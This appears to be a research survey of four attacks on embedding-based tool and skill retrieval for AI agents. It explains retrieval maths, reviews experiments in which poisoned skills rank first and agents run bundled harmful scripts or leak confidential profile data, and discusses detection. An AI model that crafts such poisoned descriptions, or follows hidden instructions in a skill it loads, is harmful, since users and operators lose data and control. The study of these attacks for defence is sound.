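# Keyword stuffing, semantic camouflage, trigger poisoning and Sybil clones: four attacks on embedding-based tool retrieval

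## How agents find tools by embedding, and where an attacker can interfere

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer, for example by querying a database, sending an e-mail or running a program for a user. It acts by calling functions known as tools. A tool's developer publishes it with a name, a description in ordinary language and a parameter schema, which lists the arguments the function takes. A skill is a larger package that contains a whole workflow, with a description, written instructions and often code. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) defines a tool as a single operation, such as reading a file, while a skill combines one or more tools with permissions and a version history. Agents find and load both in much the same way, so "tool" here means either one unless the difference matters.

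Third parties publish tools and skills in registries, which are catalogues that agents and their users can search. Each tool or skill is an entry. Many registries list servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and one server usually offers several tools. *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a crawl of the main distribution platforms that found 238,180 public skills. Registries often let strangers publish. OpenClaw, in *ClawHub*, describes its registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent as open by default, so anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload.

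An agent cannot practically read such a catalogue in full. Everything the model considers must fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the operator pays for every token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. According to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, 50 tool definitions take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tools would take two to four million. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation also says that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. When Yang and colleagues loaded a full set of only 192 skills, token cost rose by 59%, and the agent solved no more tasks than it had with no skills. They also cite benchmark results in which one relevant skill raised an agent's pass rate by 17.8%, two or three raised it by 18.6%, and four or more raised it by only 5.9%. Something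 therefore has to narrow the catalogue to a handful of entries before the model chooses.

### The retrieval pipeline

Tool selection usually has two stages. A retriever scores all the entries against the request and returns the best few. A language model, called the selector (or the planner in some papers), then chooses one of them.

Retrieval by meaning rests on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. The numbers work as coordinates, so every text becomes an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions: 384 for the embedding model in Badhe and Tiwari's experiments, 768 for the one in SkillSeek. The steps are these:

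1. The system embeds the text of each entry, usually the name and description, and stores the result in an index.
2. When a request arrives, the retriever embeds it with the same model. In this role the request is the query.
3. The retriever computes the cosine similarity between the query and each entry.
4. It returns the k entries with the highest scores, the top-k list. The selector reads their names, descriptions and schemas and picks one, or none.

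For a query vector q and an entry vector t, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|),

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Nothing in the formula measures whether the tool works, or whether its description is true. The selector is not much better placed to find out, because it too, as Badhe and Tiwari point out, relies almost entirely on descriptive text and does not observe the tool running. A few lines written by the publisher thus feed both decisions.

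Ranking by embedding similarity is called dense retrieval. Lexical retrieval ranks by shared words, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight than common ones and gives each repetition of a word less weight than the last. Lexical retrieval matches exact names well but misses synonyms. Still, on the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, plain BM25 did at least as well as an expensive search loop run by a language model in three of four settings, though each setting was tried only once.

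Hybrid retrieval ranks the entries both ways and merges the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each entry points from each list, with more points for a higher rank, and adds them up.

A reranker is a second model that reads the query and one candidate together. This allows a finer comparison than two separately computed vectors do, but it takes too much compute to run over a whole catalogue, so rerankers work on a shortlist. In SkillSeek, the dense stage returns 20 candidates by cosine similarity and the reranker cuts them to five.

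### What current products and registries use

Embedding search is common in deployed systems but far from universal. The Claude API has two built-in versions of tool search, neither of which uses embeddings. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. In the other, it writes a query in ordinary language, and BM25 ranks the tools against that query. Both search tool names, descriptions and arguments, handle up to 10,000 tools and return five results by default. Anthropic says developers who want embedding search on the Claude API must supply it themselves.

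*Tool search*, from OpenAI, describes a different design for GPT-5.4 and later models. Developers can group their tools, the model first receives only each group's name and description, and a search then loads the tools it needs. OpenAI does not state how its hosted search ranks tools. *Search for tools in your AgentCore gateway with a natural language query*, from AWS, describes what AWS calls semantic search over the tools behind a customer's own gateway, but it does not name the method either. GitHub is more explicit, and by January 2026 had announced "embedding-guided tool routing" for Copilot in VS Code, where the assistant can reach hundreds of tools.

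Registries vary just as much. ClawHub ranks skills by embedding similarity, with a boost for exact matches in the name and a small, capped term for popularity, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* reference. Smithery, a large registry of MCP servers, uses a hybrid of full-text and semantic search and returns a score from reciprocal rank fusion, according to its *Registry* documentation. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* is simpler and checks whether a server's name contains the search term as a substring.

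The purely dense retriever used in many experiments is therefore a simplification, and ClawHub comes closest to it among these open registries. Who fills the catalogue matters just as much. On the Claude, OpenAI and AWS services, the developer decides which tools are searchable, so outsiders can add text only through something the developer has connected, such as an outside MCP server. Much of the catalogue on ClawHub and Smithery consists of entries written by strangers.

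### What the attacker controls

The attacker can publish entries in an open registry and controls all of their text, as well as the code or instructions behind them. They cannot alter the embedding model, the retriever or the selector, or edit or remove other people's entries.

*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) assumes an even more limited attacker, who has no access to the target's retriever, cannot observe what it returns and has not read the competing entries. The attacker works from a set of likely user requests and a surrogate model, which is an embedding model they can run themselves in place of the unknown one. The surrogate helps only to the extent that the two models arrange texts similarly. Jawad and Brunel focus on self-service catalogues, naming the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and the GPT Store. They exclude vetted company catalogues, where an attacker would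 need something more, such as control of a trusted publisher.

Badhe and Tiwari assume an attacker with wider powers, including the ability to change existing skills and poison updates, but the retrieval attacks they describe require only new entries with well-chosen text.

### Winning retrieval and winning selection

A malicious entry has no effect until the retriever places it on the top-k list and the selector chooses it from there. A dense retriever ranks entries only by how close they are to the query in the embedding space. The selector reads their text, so a false claim of official endorsement may influence its choice even if the claim adds nothing to the similarity score. Badhe and Tiwari therefore class fabricated endorsements as attacks on selection.

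Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) isolated the second step, selection, in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. They added misleading tools to a catalogue over ten rounds and calculated, at 95% confidence, an upper limit on the probability that the agent would choose a suitable tool every time. When they forced the retriever to keep a suitable tool on the list, the limit still stayed below 0.50, so much of the failure lay with the selector. The test was strict, since one bad choice in ten rounds counted as failure, and the selectors were small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The figure is therefore a poor guide to today's strongest models, but it shows that repairing retrieval leaves selection open to attack.

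If the attacker's entries fill the whole top-k list, even a careful selector can only choose one of them or decline to use a tool. Jawad and Brunel call this top-k domination and treat it as an attack on visibility, because the benign tools are still in the catalogue but the selector never receives them.

Three measures keep these outcomes apart. Each is a share of the queries in a test:

- The hit rate is the share of queries with at least one attacker entry in the top-k list.
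- The domination rate is the share for which attacker entries fill the whole list.
- The selection rate is the share for which the selector chooses an attacker entry.

Neither the domination rate nor the selection rate can exceed the hit rate. If the selector always chooses something, the selection rate also can't fall below the domination rate. The gap between these limits can be wide, because one attacker entry among five counts as a hit just as five out of five do.

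Published figures are easy to misread because "attack success rate" can mean any of the three. Badhe and Tiwari use the term for the hit rate when they test retrieval, the selection rate when they test the selector, and completed harmful actions when they test execution. Jawad and Brunel define it as the selection rate, but they report their headline figure of up to 95% as an attack success rate in the abstract and as top-k domination in the list of contributions.

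### A toy catalogue

For simplicity, suppose all the vectors lie in a plane and the query points along 0 degrees. The catalogue holds three benign tools, at 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The attacker's tool has some other purpose, and its plain, accurate description puts it at 60 degrees. Each tool's score is the cosine of its angle.

| Entry | Angle from the query | Cosine similarity | Shown when k = 2 |
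|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tool A | 20° | 0.94 | yes |
| Benign tool B | 30° | 0.87 | yes |
| Benign tool C | 40° | 0.77 | no |
| Attacker's tool, plainly described | 60° | 0.50 | no |

With k = 2, the selector receives tools A and B. The attacker's tool ranks last, so the selector never reads its description, and flattering claims there cannot affect the selection. For a hit, the attacker needs one entry less than 30 degrees from the query, which pushes B off the list. Domination requires two entries, both less than 20 degrees away. The attacker can influence these angles only by rewriting the text, which the embedding model turns into a direction.

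In a plane, only two directions lie exactly 20 degrees from the query, one on either side. In 384 dimensions there are infinitely many, so many entries can be equally close to a query without being copies of one another.

### The four classes

The division of retrieval attacks into four classes comes from SkillSec-Eval, the evaluation framework that Badhe and Tiwari published in July 2026. They follow a skill through six stages (authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution and evolution, meaning later updates) and sort attacks by the stage whose trust assumption each one breaks. For retrieval, the assumption is that the entries returned are trustworthy as well as relevant. Badhe and Tiwari tested four attacks on it, which reached hit rates between 32% and 93% on an undefended retriever. They call the four "representative" and do not present them as a complete list; their own overview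 of threats also names retrieval collisions and ranking manipulation. They define the classes by what the attacker does:

- In keyword stuffing, the attacker packs an entry with words from the target domain to raise its similarity to queries about that domain.
- In semantic camouflage, the attacker hides harmful behaviour behind a coherent, relevant description, so that the entry ranks as an honest tool would.
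- In trigger poisoning, the attacker writes specific phrases into an entry so that it comes up for chosen queries.
- In Sybil publication, or Sybil cloning, the attacker publishes many similar variants of one malicious tool so that they take up more of the results.

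## Keyword stuffing: loading a description with the words users search for

Keyword stuffing needs only one entry. Its description is distinguished by the large number of words from the target domain, which Badhe and Tiwari include in their definition. The attacker cares little about how the description reads. An entry aimed at database work, for example, might name every common database engine and maintenance task, regardless of what its code does.

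### Stuffing in web search

In 1996, before Google existed, the Boston Herald reported that site operators were padding their pages with hundreds of irrelevant words to get into search results. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) uses "web spamming" for any attempt to get a page ranked higher than it deserves, and lists several ways to do this with words alone. Spammers repeated a few terms to rank for a few queries (repetition) or added many unrelated terms to rank for many queries (dumping). They also inserted terms into copied text or joined phrases from other pages. A stuffed tool description usually combines repetition and dumping.

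Google still bans keyword stuffing, which it defines in its spam policies as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. It says these keywords often appear in a list or out of context. Danny Sullivan of Google advised site owners to write as they would for people, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Keyword Stuffing Isn't About The Number Of Times A Word Is Repeated*.

### Why lexical ranking limits the gain

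The discount that BM25 applies to repeated words can be calculated exactly. Each query word that occurs in a text adds to the text's score, and the size of the addition is the word's rarity weight multiplied by

f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + bL)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs, and L is the length of the text divided by the average length in the catalogue. The constant k₁ sets how fast repetitions lose value, and b sets how much length matters. With k₁ = 1.2 and a text of average length, the factor becomes 2.2f / (f + 1.2). The last column below uses b = 0.75, a common setting.

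| Occurrences of the word | Factor, text of average length | Factor, text five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 2.08 | 1.77 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Twenty mentions are therefore worth only about twice as much as one. If the padding also makes the text five times as long as the average, those twenty mentions score no more than five would in a text of average length. The length penalty affects dumping even more, because each word in the long list occurs only once and scores 0.38, compared with 1.00 for the same word in an honest competitor's description of average length.

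The BM25 version of tool search on the Claude API limits how much an entry can gain by repeating words. Suppose a query has three equally rare words. An honest description that uses each word once scores 3.00, while an entry that repeats only one of them cannot exceed 2.20. Repeating all three in a text of normal length does raise the score, but to at most 2.2 times that of the honest description.

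### How added words turn an embedding

An embedding model, or encoder, splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, using the other tokens as context. It then reduces these to a single vector, either by averaging them or by taking the vector of one special token. The model has no term that counts words, and this single vector has to represent the whole description. Database words shift its direction towards other texts about databases, while the rest of the description shifts it elsewhere.

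Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested how well this picture fits. They embedded whole documents, embedded each sentence separately, and then looked for the weights that best rebuilt the document's vector d from the sentence vectors s₁ to sₙ:

d ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The weighted sum explained an average of 87.6% of the variation in the document vectors across eight models and five datasets. The formula is only a rough guide for stuffed descriptions, because a list of keywords is not a sentence, but it makes the effect of stuffing easy to estimate.

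In the toy catalogue, the query lies at 0 degrees and the attacker's plain description at 60. Suppose the added keywords, embedded alone, would point at 10 degrees. If they carry 2.2 times the weight of the original description, the sum of the two vectors points at 25 degrees. The entry's cosine similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.91, and it displaces tool B, which scores 0.87. Tool A keeps its place with 0.94, so the attacker has a hit but not domination.

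Doubling the weight of the keywords again would bring the entry to about 19 degrees from the query, just ahead of tool A. However many keywords the attacker adds, the entry can't get closer to the query than the keywords themselves, which are at 10 degrees. Dense retrieval therefore also limits what keyword stuffing can gain, but the limit depends on the choice of words and, unlike BM25's, wasn't designed in.

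Dumping works less well here than repetition. If an entry gives equal weight to keywords from two unrelated domains whose vectors are orthogonal, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. For n such domains the cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.50 for four. Under BM25, extra domains lower the entry's score only through the length penalty. In a single vector, each added domain also reduces the entry's similarity to the others, so the entry ends up fairly close to many queries but not very close to any of them.

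### Early, short and literal text

The weights in that sum are not equal, and some words may have no weight at all. Every encoder has an input limit, and systems usually cut off any text beyond it, so keywords in the removed text don't affect the embedding. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) examines eight models with limits ranging from 512 tokens for the older BERT-base to 32,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. Badhe and Tiwari state neither the limit in their experiment nor the length of their stuffed entries, so it is unclear how much of the stuffing their encoder processed.

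Within the limit, early text usually counts for more. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after, grouping the models by how they represent word position. When the placeholder made up a fifth of the text, the cosine between the old and new embeddings in one group was 0.885 (an angle of about 28 degrees) if the placeholder came first and 0.963 (about 16 degrees) if it came last. With the placeholder at the front, the angle was about 35 degrees in the most sensitive group and about 11 degrees in the most robust.

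Newer models have the same bias. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark of 310 datasets in 10 languages, tested ten popular embedding models. Most favoured early text, and the bias grew with document length. One, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late text.

Yu and colleagues traced the direction of the bias largely to training data. They trained each of their eight models four times, on about 41,000 examples per run. The passage that answered the query was always at the beginning of the document in one run, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. In the fourth run, its position varied evenly across the document. All eight models favoured the position they had been trained on, and training on evenly spread positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. Common public training sets place the relevant passage early, which explains why most retrievers favour the beginning of a document.

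For tools, the effect of position is probably modest. When Yu and colleagues moved the same evidence through a document, the cosine similarity changed by only about 0.02, even in models trained entirely on early evidence. The bias is also weaker in short texts, and a tool definition takes up 200 to 400 tokens by Anthropic's figures. A difference of 0.02 can still decide a ranking where many entries lie close together, as in Badhe and Tiwari's catalogue, with 20 to 25 similar skills in each domain.

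Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked at further biases that bear directly on stuffing. For each one they built 250 pairs of documents that both answered the same question and differed in a single respect. The retrievers preferred documents that:

- spelled a name exactly as the query did;
- contained the relevant sentence and nothing else;
- repeated the name from the query.

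Repetition had a weaker effect than exact spelling or brevity. The encoder does not count words, but repeating the user's own words still raises the score, and synonyms work less well. Longer descriptions score lower because unrelated text dilutes the part that matches. An attacker therefore gains more by replacing the description with keywords than by appending them to a long one.

In a final test, Fayyaz and colleagues combined several biases. One document named the subject of the question three times but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Each of the eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases, and most did so in under 3%. The test was deliberately harsh. Legitimate tool descriptions rarely surround their purpose with unrelated text, so a stuffed entry would compete against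 clearer descriptions than the one in this test.

### Experiments with inserted keywords

The closest to a controlled test of keyword stuffing comes from document search. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted either a query's main words or the whole query into passages unrelated to it, and checked whether the altered passage reached the top five in a collection of more than eight million. They tested five dense retrievers on two kinds of passage, ordinary prose and randomly chosen words. The table gives the range of success rates across the retrievers when the query text was inserted at the start, which are in effect hit rates for k = 5 and a single attacker entry.

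| Inserted text | Into unrelated prose | Into scrambled words |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, once | 0.4–5.4% | 1.0–15.5% |
| Keywords, three times | 13.2–31.8% | 36.3–42.9% |
| Whole query, once | 0.0–18.4% | 5.6–43.1% |
| Whole query, three times | 34.0–46.8% | 53.4–74.6% |

Repetition mattered most. A single set of keywords seldom had much effect, but three sets in ordinary prose put the passage in the top five in up to a third of cases. The keywords worked better in gibberish, possibly because, as Tamber and Lin suggest, scrambled text has no coherent topic to compete with the inserted words. Dense retrievers therefore do not penalize unreadable text, which may even help the attacker.

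Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones, as with BGE-large and BGE-base. The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because the inserted words came from the query being tested, whereas a real attacker has to guess what users will type. Badhe and Tiwari's test is closer to that situation, and in it stuffed entries reached the top five for about 47% of queries.

Keywords seem to affect a capable language model far less than a retriever. Tamber and Lin also asked GPT-4o to grade the altered passages for relevance from 0 to 3. It graded at most 1% of the passages with inserted keywords 2 or higher, regardless of where the keywords were placed or how often they appeared. The much smaller Llama-3.1 8B also rarely gave such grades in most settings, but it did so for 22.3% of scrambled passages with keywords at the end. Grading a passage is different from choosing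 among five tools that may all look relevant, but the contrast with retrievers suggests that stuffing is mainly an attack on the retriever, and that a strong selector will often reject a stuffed entry if a better one is on the list.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, has no separate category for keyword stuffing. It lists "keyword engineering", described as packing a description with hundreds of common search terms, as an example of preference manipulation (MCP-15), where the attacker tries to bias the choice between interchangeable tools. Nearly the same example appears under tool shadowing (MCP-13), where a malicious tool imitates a trusted one. A scenario under tool description poisoning (MCP-10) combines the technique with a hidden instruction to the model.

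The overlap arises because, in Shen and colleagues' account, the host application presents all available tools to the language model. With no separate retriever to attack, keywords can only influence the model's choice. That fits an agent with a few connected servers. In a system with a retrieval stage, a defence that cleans up descriptions just before the selector reads them doesn't help honest tools that have already been pushed off the retrieved list. Hundreds of search terms may also work poorly against a dense retriever, because its input length is limited and terms from unrelated domains pull the embedding in different directions.

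### The trace of a stuffed entry

A registry can look for several signs of keyword stuffing. A stuffed description repeats domain words more often than its meaning requires, often near the beginning, and lists largely unrelated capabilities. It also has low fluency, which software can measure as high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts each next word poorly.

The registry can find another sign of stuffing only by comparing the entry with many queries. An entry stuffed for several domains is moderately similar to queries from all of them, whereas an ordinary tool is close to a few kinds of request and far from the rest. This sign disappears if the attacker targets a single domain, though the description may still be repetitive.

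Crude stuffing is easy to spot in the text. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on passages with inserted content, and across seven test collections it missed at most 0.5% of those with inserted keywords. But the training insertions were made in the same mechanical way as the test ones, so keywords written into proper sentences would be harder to catch. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the passages in a collection of finance questions and answers, much of it informal writing by ordinary users.

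Legitimate tool descriptions resemble keyword stuffing more than legitimate web pages do. Many contain lists of tags, product names and file formats, which any language model would score as low in fluency. Tools in the same domain also share most of their vocabulary. A database tool's description needs words like "query", "table" and "index" for users to find it, so a simple count of domain words would flag many legitimate database tools.

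### Two hard cases

An honest office tool might convert documents, merge PDFs, edit spreadsheets, extract text from scans and email the results. Its description would be a long list of loosely related capabilities, with an embedding at a moderate distance from many queries, and could be mistaken for a stuffed one. Badhe and Tiwari's definition depends on whether someone has raised the similarity "artificially", which can't be determined from the wording alone. A description-behaviour check, which compares the description with what the tool's code or instructions do, gives better evidence. If each listed capability corresponds to a working function, the list is accurate.

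The check does not catch every case, because a publisher can stuff a description with words that are all true. A working spreadsheet tool whose description mentions spreadsheets thirty times is spam, but it is not malicious, and removing it would deprive users of something useful. Google has faced the same problem with web pages. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a Google representative said the search engine may ignore the stuffed part of a page and rank the rest, since such pages sometimes hold useful information. A registry could similarly ignore the stuffing by embedding a short, neutral summary of each tool in place of the publisher's text, although someone would have to write the summary and make sure it was accurate.

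The other hard case is an entry that copies a likely user query word for word. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) calls this "stuffing" and uses it as a simple baseline. A passage with the attacker's content alone never appeared in the top ten, but appending the target query brought it there in more than 30% of cases on average. The table above is consistent with this, since whole queries beat keywords in nearly every comparison. Earlier attacks on question-answering systems, such as PoisonedRAG, also included the query, placing it in front of the planted text.

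Under the SkillSec-Eval classes, though, a single copied query fits trigger poisoning better. The added text is short and readable, and it targets one request instead of a whole domain. It produces very high similarity to a few queries, whereas stuffing produces moderate similarity to many. An entry that copies fifty queries in a row counts as stuffing again. There is no sharp boundary between the two classes, but the number of different requests the added text is meant to match is a more useful criterion than whether it consists of keywords or sentences.

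As with the office tool, copying user queries into a description is legitimate if the tool does what the queries describe. Badhe and Tiwari count example usages among the ordinary parts of a skill's description, along with its name and tags, and a good example looks just like something a user would type.

An attacker can also hide most signs of keyword stuffing by having a language model rewrite the keyword list as smooth prose. Badhe and Tiwari evaluated each of their retrieval attacks in a naive form and in a form optimised with a language model's help. Without the repetition and clumsy lists, the description reads like that of any relevant tool, and a reader can show that it is false only by comparing it with the code.

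## Semantic camouflage: a relevant description that hides harmful behaviour

A camouflaged entry has a description that most registries would accept. The text is fluent, fits the request and may even be true, but it does not mention the entry's harmful instructions or code. Badhe and Tiwari created such entries for their test by automatically altering benign skills. For example, a database skill might speed up slow queries as described but also copy the tables it reads to an outside server.

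In the toy catalogue, such a description might point at 21 degrees, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the query. The entry would rank second, behind tool A (0.94), and push tool B (0.87) off the list of two. Its rank doesn't reveal the harmful behaviour, because a harmless tool with the same description would get the same score.

### Whether camouflage attacks retrieval

The hidden behaviour does not affect a tool's ranking. Replacing the harmful code with honest code would leave the embedded name and description, and therefore the score, unchanged. One could object that semantic camouflage is therefore not an attack on retrieval, since the retriever has correctly found a relevant tool and the attack starts only when the agent runs it. Badhe and Tiwari's framework gives this objection some support, because nearly the same deception appears at two other stages. They call it metadata deception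 when a registry admits the entry and planner deception when the selector chooses it.

They can reply that a camouflaged entry is relevant but not trustworthy, so it still breaks the trust assumption they assign to retrieval. It also takes a place on the list that would otherwise have gone to a legitimate tool.

Removing the hidden behaviour, keeping the description and ranking the entry again would test the objection. If the entry comes up just as often, the hidden behaviour contributed nothing to its retrieval. Badhe and Tiwari report a 61% hit rate for camouflage, but no such comparison. Their clusters average 22 skills, so one extra skill of average relevance would reach the top five for about 5 in 23 queries in its domain, or 22%. The gap between 22% and 61% could come from better-written descriptions or from several attacker entries per domain, and they do not say how many they added.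 The 61% figure also conflicts with their reported average of 0.42 attacker entries per top-five list, because that average can't be lower than the hit rate.

The objection is therefore right about the mechanism when the index holds only names and descriptions. Semantic camouflage is still a useful class for a defender, since comparing code with description takes far less work for a few retrieved entries than for a whole catalogue. But the objection fails when the index also includes the instructions where the attacker has hidden something.

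### What hiding costs when the whole skill is indexed

According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026), registries commonly embed a skill's specification, the SKILL.md file. This file contains the skill's instructions as well as its description. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that indexing the instructions improves retrieval. In its tests of 75 tasks against about 80,000 skills, leaving out the instructions lowered the share of tasks for which a correct skill ranked first by 37 to 44 percentage points. For the strongest untuned system, the share fell from 68% to 24%. However, the agent initially sees only names and descriptions, so it selects a skill without seeing a harmful instruction in the body of the file, even though the retriever ranks the text that contains it.

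In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hinders an attacker. They extended the SkillRouter benchmark, sorting its 75 tasks into eight clusters and using a pool of 2,000 honest skills that always included the correct ones. For each cluster and each of eight kinds of harm, such as data theft or deletion, they added one poisoned skill to the pool. It was meant to do an honest skill's job, but its instructions also led the agent to run a bundled harmful script. An attack succeeded only if the poisoned skill ranked first and the script ran.

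The benign skill ranked first for 100% of tasks. Skills poisoned with SkillJect, an earlier automated method that does not optimise for retrieval, ranked first for about 11%, and the whole attack succeeded for 10.0%. Najjar and colleagues then tested their own method, CORSA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the skill's name, description and instructions but leaves the script unchanged. The first stage rewards only a first-place ranking, and the second also requires the script to run. With CORSA, the poisoned skill ranked first for 32.3% of tasks, and the whole attack succeeded for 22.0%.

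So the hidden content does affect the ranking here, and it hurts the attacker. The results also support the reply to the objection, because once a CORSA skill ranked first, the agent ran the harmful script in about two thirds of cases (22.0 out of 32.3), often without any further vetting.

The fall from 100% to 11% probably exaggerates the loss of similarity. An honest skill for the task always stays in the pool, so even a slightly lower score can move the poisoned one out of first place. In the toy catalogue, the camouflaged entry scores only 0.006 below tool A, so it never ranks first but appears in every list of two. *MetaCascade* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Skill-Inject, another earlier attack. Across four collections of skills, the poisoned skill ranked first for 31% to 40% of queries but reached the top five for 80% to 88%. If the selector chooses from five entries, the top-five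 range is the relevant one.

Any text unrelated to the task dilutes an embedding, and an instruction to run a strange script is unrelated to most tasks. The drop therefore does not mean that routers, as these studies call the retrieval stage for skills, recognise harmful content.

Najjar and colleagues also tested a variant of CORSA that rewarded injected text for blending smoothly into the rest of the skill. First-place retrieval improved, but end-to-end success fell. This fits their explanation for using two stages, which is that text about the task helps the ranking, while the agent needs a clear instruction before it will run the script. If the attacker hides that instruction better from the router, the agent is also more likely to miss it.

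Success also varied widely between clusters. CORSA skills ranked first in 91.7% of attempts in the smallest cluster (three document tasks) and 17.3% in the largest (13 data-science tasks). Success did not fall steadily with size across the clusters in between, but it seems hard to keep a single description close to many different requests, as with keywords from several domains.

### New wording, new tasks and other routers

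CORSA assumes an attacker who can query the router for scores and knows which language model the agent uses. A real attacker would often have to optimise against substitutes and guess the requests. Najjar and colleagues therefore tested the finished skills, without further changes, on 72 reworded tasks and 72 new tasks from the same clusters.

| Tasks | CORSA: ranked first | CORSA: end-to-end success | SkillJect: end-to-end success |
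|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Reworded | 30.0% | 11.5% | 1.0% |
| New, same cluster | 13.9% | 5.4% | 0.2% |

Rewording hardly changed the ranking but halved end-to-end success. The agent also completed the user's own task less often (15.8% of cases, down from 38.8%), so some runs may have failed before reaching the script. The ranking also got worse on new tasks. A 5.4% success rate is low for a single request, but a published skill can be retrieved for thousands of requests.

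The poisoned skills also worked on routers they were not optimised for. Najjar and colleagues optimised them for three routers and tested them on five: BM25, a dense router using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and three that combine an embedding model with a reranker. The table shows how often the poisoned skill ranked first.

| Optimised for | BM25 | OpenAI embeddings | SkillRouter + reranker | R3 + reranker | Qwen3 + reranker |
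|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.8% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 14.8% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 24.1% | 26.5% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 13.1% |
| SkillRouter + reranker | 37.8% | 16.4% | 38.3% | 33.3% | 9.8% |

Skills written for lexical retrieval lost more than half their success on the dense router. Skills written for the dense router lost little on lexical retrieval, and their end-to-end success rose slightly, from 16.4% to 17.8%. The Qwen3 pair, whose two models have 8 billion parameters each, resisted best. Each row covers only one kind of harm, so small differences mean little, but switching routers doesn't remove the threat. Switching agents didn't remove it either. The skills were optimised in OpenAI's Codex, but in OpenHands, another coding agent, they still ranked first for 32.0% of tasks and succeeded for 16.2%.

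### One part for the retriever, one for the selector

Camouflage gets a malicious tool onto the retrieved list, but the selector may still choose a legitimate one. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that splits the malicious tool's description into two consecutive parts, R for retrieval and S for selection. The attacker cannot see the real requests, catalogue, retriever or language model, so they write both parts using substitutes for these.

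For R, a language model receives a few sample requests and writes a general description of a tool that would handle them. This works because a description of what a tool does resembles the requests the tool can answer. For S, one language model proposes variants, another acts as the selector, and the variants it chooses most often go on to the next round. Shi and colleagues also have a version that adjusts individual tokens using the gradients of open models, but the first version shows more clearly what R and S each do. They tested each part separately on one task, with GPT-4o as the selector and a list of five tools.

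| Description contains | Hit rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100% | 99% |
| R only | 100% | 5% |
| S only | 65% | 63% |

R alone is close to what an honest developer would write. It reached the list every time, but the selector chose it for only 5% of requests, compared with 20% for an even choice among five tools. Badhe and Tiwari's planner deception, which also relies on a legitimate-looking description, did little better at 9.9%. In ToolHijacker's test catalogue, four or five honest tools could do each target task, so a camouflaged entry would presumably do better without that competition. S reached the list less often than R, but the selector chose it nearly every time it appeared.

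Shi and colleagues ran the complete attack on seven tasks in each of two catalogues, with eight language models as selectors. The version just described had a hit rate of 100% among 199 tools and 95% among 9,650. In the single-task test it ranked first for 89% of requests, far more often than CORSA's skills. The comparison is loose, and ToolHijacker's task was easier because it optimised only a short description, with no harmful instructions in the text to dilute it.

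### Harmless-looking text and the selector

Several other attacks show how plausible wording can influence a model once it can see the tool. Of the attacks in this table, only ToolHijacker involves a retriever, so the other results concern only tool selection.

| Attack | What the selector saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker (Shi and colleagues) | the top five from a retriever | selection rate 78–100% |
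| Attractive Metadata Attack (Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*) | a fixed set of tools | selection rate 81–96% if the attacker knew the domain and its tools, 23–83% if not |
| ToolTweak (Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*) | the same five tools each time | selection rate 34–82%, up from about 20% |
| Descriptor manipulation (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*) | every tool description | unsafe tool calls in up to 36% of trials |

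The Attractive Metadata Attack comes closest to camouflage in its aims. Mo and colleagues had a language model write names, descriptions and parameter schemas for a malicious tool, and kept the versions that agents chose most often. The text contained no commands to the agent and met all the format rules. Each agent held a made-up user profile with 11 personal details that its system prompt marked as confidential. When the attacker knew the domain, the agents passed on most of these details and still completed 86% to nearly 100% of the users' tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

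Knowing the domain mattered much more for some models than others. Without that knowledge, the selection rate fell from 81% to 23% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 96% to 83% for Gemma-3 27B. All four models in this experiment are now old.

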